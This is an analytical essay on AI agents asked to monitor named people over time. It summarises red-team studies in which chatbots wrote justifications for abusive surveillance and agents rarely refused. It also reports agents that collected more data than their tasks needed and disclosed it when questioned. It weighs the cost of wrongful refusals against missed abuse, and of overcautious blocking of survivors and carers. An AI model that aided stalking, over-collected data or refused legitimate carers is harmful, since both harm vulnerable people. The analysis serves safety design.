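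Lyu and colleagues then prefaced the prompts with a short statement that the request was being evaluated against the EU directive on violence against women and that supporting digital abuse would count as harmful. All six chatbots then refused almost every request. The four permissive ones could therefore recognise the abuse, but didn't treat it as a reason to refuse unless reminded.

A company could easily add such a preamble to its product, but the study can't show whether that would be wise. Every request in the study was abusive, so a chatbot that refused everything would have got a perfect score. The same preamble might lead an agent to refuse to help a daughter check on her mother each day, even if the mother had asked her to.

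Criticising a chatbot after it had answered had much less effect. ChatGPT and Claude always acknowledged the harm within the same conversation, but when the researchers sent the same prompts in new conversations that day, both repeated about 96% of their failures. If a chatbot lectures a user for monitoring someone, the user can start a new conversation.

The study tested whether models available in December 2025 would write justifications for monitoring, not whether they would carry out ongoing monitoring. A chatbot might write an excuse for monitoring someone but decline to do it, or decline to write the excuse but do the monitoring. The prompts were also all in English and mostly single messages, whereas a real user could lead an agent towards abuse over several weeks.

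### Newer models and agents

A later test suggests that direct requests still often succeed. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Hussain (2026) put 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026, and it gave substantive guidance for 33 of them (60%). The requests ranged from camera networks to profiling individuals and were meant to show what ChatGPT could produce, so the 60% does not estimate how often it helps ordinary users spy on someone. Hussain left agents to future research.

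Chen and colleagues tested agents, but they used older models and studied single profiles of people rather than recurring monitoring. Refusals fell to 0% for most of the models once they could search the web. Leading models refused about one request in thirty when run in the agent the researchers built.

A plausible explanation for the contrast with Claude's 96.6% is that Lyu and colleagues described the abuse in every prompt, whereas a request to compile what is known about a named person looks like ordinary research. Most standing tasks would look ordinary too. "Tell me anything new about Maria Garcia" contains no threat or mention of a relationship, so a model that relies on the user to describe the abuse will usually accept it.

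There appears to be no published test of how the models of late 2026 handle standing tasks about named people. A useful test would have both legitimate and abusive watchers request the same task, run it for several weeks, and introduce a sign partway through that the watched person objects. It would count wrongful refusals as well as missed abuse.

### What the companies' rules allow

Of the rules AI companies set for their users, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (effective 12 November 2026) comes closest to addressing standing tasks. It forbids users to track people without their consent by monitoring their location, movements, online activities, communications or associations. The ban covers tracking in real time, "on an ongoing basis", or through analysis of data collected earlier. Searching six months of saved reports for new patterns could therefore break the rule even if the agent had stopped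 checking on the person.

Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of its changes as clarifications and links them partly to surveillance misuse the company had seen over the past year. Users are responsible for what their agents do through browsers and connected accounts. Cornelißen points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) that a user can't escape blame by saying the agent acted on its own initiative.

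Anthropic makes exceptions for tracking that people have agreed to, such as fraud screening on a bank account, and for consumer apps where the user has opted in. It also exempts journalism, content moderation, authorised security research and some other work, provided nobody uses them for the prohibited purposes. That condition is circular, because tracking someone without consent is itself a prohibited purpose. Anthropic presumably means that calling something journalism doesn't excuse stalking, but the condition leaves unclear whether a reporter may track a minister without consent.

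Anthropic's earlier advice on agents, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, rules out monitoring people's online activities, behaviour or movements "without notification or consent". The natural reading is that notice is enough, so a father could monitor his adult daughter's movements over her objections as long as he told her. The Usage Policy, however, requires her consent. The policy should prevail, because Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) introduced the advice as a supplement that does not replace it. The advice is still useful on credentials, because it specifically forbids using another person's stored login without authorisation.

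OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, protect a narrower class of information. They ban attempts to monitor, combine or profile people's "private or sensitive information" without their authorisation. This ban clearly does not cover a fan who follows a singer's tour dates. It is less clear whether a runner's public log becomes sensitive once an agent works out her routine from it. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists no change to the rules on monitoring people.

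Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans generating or distributing content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent", though Google may allow exceptions, including where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. That public-benefit exception could cover a reporter, but it may not cover a survivor's safety check, which mainly benefits one person.

| Company | What it forbids without consent or authorisation | Main exceptions | Parents and carers |
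|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tracking a person, including their online activities | Agreed tracking, opt-in apps, journalism | No mention |
| OpenAI | Monitoring, combining or profiling private or sensitive information | Case-by-case approval for specific partners | No mention |
| Google | Content that tracks or monitors people | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses; substantial public benefit | No mention |

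None of the three companies explains what these rules mean for a parent or carer. Neither a 9-year-old nor a man with advanced dementia can give informed consent, so a literal reading of Anthropic's and Google's rules would forbid even careful monitoring of either. OpenAI's word "authorization" leaves slightly more room, because the man may have authorised his son in advance through a power of attorney. OpenAI also offers parental controls, so it evidently accepts some oversight by parents.

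The companies probably don't intend to ban careful parents, and may rarely act against them. But a rule that forbids more than its author means to prevent gives honest users little guidance and leaves the model to infer which breaches matter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared Anthropic's old and new texts and found that the company may now act when it suspects a violation, whereas before it had to learn of one. It has also added warnings and limits to its possible responses. Those milder steps matter to a carer, because suspending the son's account could also end the checks that protect his father.

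Each company could close the gap with a few sentences permitting open, age-appropriate monitoring by parents, monitoring within a proxy's legal authority, and limited safety alerts for people at risk from the person being monitored. Dishonest users would claim these exceptions too, so the exceptions would have to limit what the agent reports as well as who may ask.

### Wrongful refusals and missed abuse

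Any check that stops abusive monitoring will also stop some legitimate monitoring. Suppose users make 10,000 requests for recurring monitoring of a named person, and 3% are abusive. A check that stops 90% of the abusive requests and 10% of the legitimate ones would stop 270 abusive requests and 970 legitimate ones.

- Of the 300 abusive requests, it stops 270 and misses 30.
- Of the 9,700 legitimate requests, it stops 970.

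The check is right nine times out of ten for each group, but 78% of the people it stops have done nothing wrong. It wrongly refuses 970 people and stops 270 abusive watches, so it does more good than harm only if the average abusive watch causes more than about 3.6 times as much harm as the average wrongful refusal.

In general, this threshold is (1 − p) × f ÷ (p × s), where p is the share of requests that are abusive, s is the share of abusive requests the check stops, and f is the share of legitimate requests it stops. If 1% of requests were abusive, the threshold would rise to 11. All these figures are invented, and the true share of abusive requests is unknown.

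An abusive watch can end in a killing, while a fan who is refused can open the tour page himself. But most abusive watches don't end in violence, and some wrongful refusals are very harmful, so a threshold of 3.6 may be harder to pass than those two cases suggest. A survivor's request resembles a stalker's more than a fan's does, so the check will probably stop survivors more often than other legitimate users. If a refusal leaves a survivor without warning that her abuser has moved nearby, she could be killed.

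The same check works much better if the agent applies it only to the riskiest requests. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 requests ask for someone's whereabouts or private details, and these include 250 of the 300 abusive ones.

| | Whereabouts or private details | Everything else | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Abusive requests | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| Abusive requests stopped | 225 | 45 | 270 |
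| Legitimate requests stopped | 75 | 895 | 970 |
| Harm threshold | 0.3 | 20 | 3.6 |

Checking only the first group would stop 225 abusive watchers and wrongly refuse 75 people. Extending the check to everyone else would stop another 45 abusers but wrongly refuse another 895 people. The type of information is therefore a good guide to when an agent should be suspicious, and it doesn't depend on the user's honesty.

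The calculation assumes that stopping a request prevents the whole harm. In practice, an abusive watcher may use another product or go back to looking by hand. Legitimate users can do the same, so the harm prevented and the benefit lost are both smaller than calculated, though not necessarily by the same amount. The calculation also treats every stop as a refusal. If the agent asks a question or offers a more limited report instead, mistakenly stopping a legitimate user does much less harm.

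### Refusals and questions

Since an agent can't verify the user's story, it should consider what would happen if the story were false. It can then choose a response that helps an honest user without giving a liar much he could use to hurt someone.

An AI agent should refuse whenever something rules out the monitoring, such as a court order that forbids contact. It should also refuse by default to keep a running record of an adult's movements if it has only the user's word that that person agreed.

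Refusing can help even though, as Lyu and colleagues note, users can switch to a more permissive provider. Switching takes some effort, and a few people will use the pause to reconsider. A company is also responsible for what its own product does, even if a competitor's would have done the same.

When an agent refuses to track a woman for a man, it should explain that it doesn't keep records of where adults go without their agreement, which applies whatever his relationship to her. If it says instead that it won't help because she is his former girlfriend, he will call her his sister next time. It should also avoid treating him as guilty, since he may be one of the many legitimate users whom a check stops by mistake. If the user reports being in danger, the agent can suggest the police, a victims' service or a custody notification scheme.

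A clarifying question hinders a legitimate user less than a refusal does, but a dishonest user can lie in reply. "Did she agree to this?" is a poor question because anyone can see that "yes" is the right answer and type it. "What will you do when you get an alert?" is better because the answer can change the task. For example, if a woman says she will avoid a certain part of town, she needs to know only the general area, so the agent can leave out the address.

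The agent should use the answer to narrow the task, and should not treat it as automatic permission for a more intrusive one. The agent can also compare later requests with the answer and point out when the purpose has changed.

Too many questions would put off honest users, and a survivor shouldn't have to describe her abuse to get a simple alert. The agent can instead ask about the danger she needs to avoid.

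### Narrower alerts and notice

An agent can often replace a full report with an alert about one kind of event, such as an unusually large payment by the user's father. If the user is lying about his motives, he gets less information to misuse.

However, the agent may still read everything to find the one thing it reports. *PrivacyPeek* reports that all ten agents it tested collected more data than their tasks needed. Questioning the agents after they had finished led to disclosures in 17% to 58% of cases, depending on the agent, and the rates were among the highest for social media, healthcare, legal services and finance. The son could therefore accept a narrow alert and then ask the agent what else it saw.

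To prevent this, the designers have to limit what the agent can open and keep, as well as what it reports. The son's agent could receive an alert from the bank instead of a login to the account. Where it has to read more, it should delete what it doesn't need after each run. Deleting this data makes the agent less useful, since it can't later compare a strange payment with last month's spending, but it leaves less for a dishonest user to ask about.

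A short alert can still be dangerous. "She has moved to Leeds" may be all that a stalker needs to start looking, so shortening an alert is no substitute for leaving out the dangerous fact.

Notifying the target helps test the user's story, because the target knows whether it is true. If a daughter's agent tells her mother what it checks and how to stop it, the mother can immediately correct a false claim that she consented. Notice suits most monitoring within families and any task that depends on the target's agreement.

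For some tasks, such as a fraud investigation or a survivor's safety check, notifying the monitored person can defeat the purpose or do harm. Even when there is no good reason for secrecy, a woman could be terrified by a message from an unknown agent saying that someone is following her every post, and a cruel man might set up the task to frighten her this way. If a court has forbidden him to contact her, he could use the notice to reach her anyway.

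Delivering the notice to the target is also difficult. If the agent sends it to an email account that the watcher controls, he can delete it before she sees it. If the agent has to search for her contact details, it will collect more information about her to protect her.

The agent can partly solve this by asking the user whether it may tell the target. A daughter will often say yes. If a user claims that his wife agreed but insists that she must not hear about the task, he has contradicted himself, and the agent should disregard his claim of consent. A survivor can say no without contradicting herself, because she never claimed that the man agreed.

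### Expiry dates and reassessment

An expiry date on a monitoring task makes the user decide again whether to keep watching. If the purpose doesn't suggest a date, the task could stop after a month unless the user renews it.

An expiry date stops monitoring that continues only because someone forgot about it, but it does little against a determined stalker, who will renew every time. Renewal would achieve more if the agent asked for the current reason and showed how many checks it had already run. A man who reads that his agent has looked at a woman's profile 720 times in a month may see his behaviour differently.

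Expiry can also harm the target. If a wellbeing check lapses while the daughter is on holiday, her mother may fall and lie on the floor for a day, believing that someone will notice. For tasks that protect the target, the agent should warn the user and the target well before the check expires and confirm to both when it has ended, so that neither keeps relying on it.

After the task starts, the target may block the user, turn 18, or post a request to be left alone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) similarly says of violence that a message may seem harmless by itself while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse. An agent that reassesses the task at each run can act on such changes only if it remembers the earlier runs, because without that memory it would keep approving a search that looks harmless by itself.

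But the more often an agent reassesses a legitimate task, the more likely it is to stop it by mistake. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping the task, and the mistakes are independent, a task reassessed daily has a 26% chance of being wrongly stopped within 30 days and a 97% chance within a year. The agent should therefore check each day whether anything relevant has changed, such as the user's instructions, the sources or the target's response, and make a full reassessment only if something has.

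Remembering the series also means keeping a record of the user, and sometimes showing it to human reviewers. At OpenAI, trained staff review flagged accounts in context, including patterns of behaviour over time. Similar reviews of standing tasks could catch abuse that software misses, but the reviewers would also read about the target, who agreed to neither the monitoring nor the review. A company should reserve human review for serious signs of danger and show reviewers only the information about the target that they need.

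When the agent stops a task, the reason may be sensitive. An agent that says "I've stopped because she has applied for a protective order" could alert an abusive man to the application and provoke him. The agent can say that it can no longer continue, without revealing what it found. This is less open than users normally deserve and may baffle an honest user, so the company should let users appeal to a person who can review the case.

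### The same request from two people

If a user asks only to be told when a named person moves house, the agent can't tell whether the user is an abuse survivor or a man whose former girlfriend has cut off contact. It can combine several safeguards into one response that is acceptable in both cases.

The agent could ask what the user would do with an alert, then offer to report only whether public sources indicate that the person is in one area. The user would choose that area at the start and couldn't keep changing it. The agent would keep no record of the person's other activities and would stop after three months unless the user renewed the task.

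The survivor would get a warning if her abuser appeared in her town, but not if he rented a flat just outside it. The man would usually learn nothing, because his former girlfriend could be almost anywhere else. If she moved back to the area he chose, he would find out from the alert. The agent could reduce that risk by refusing both requests, but then the survivor would get no warning.
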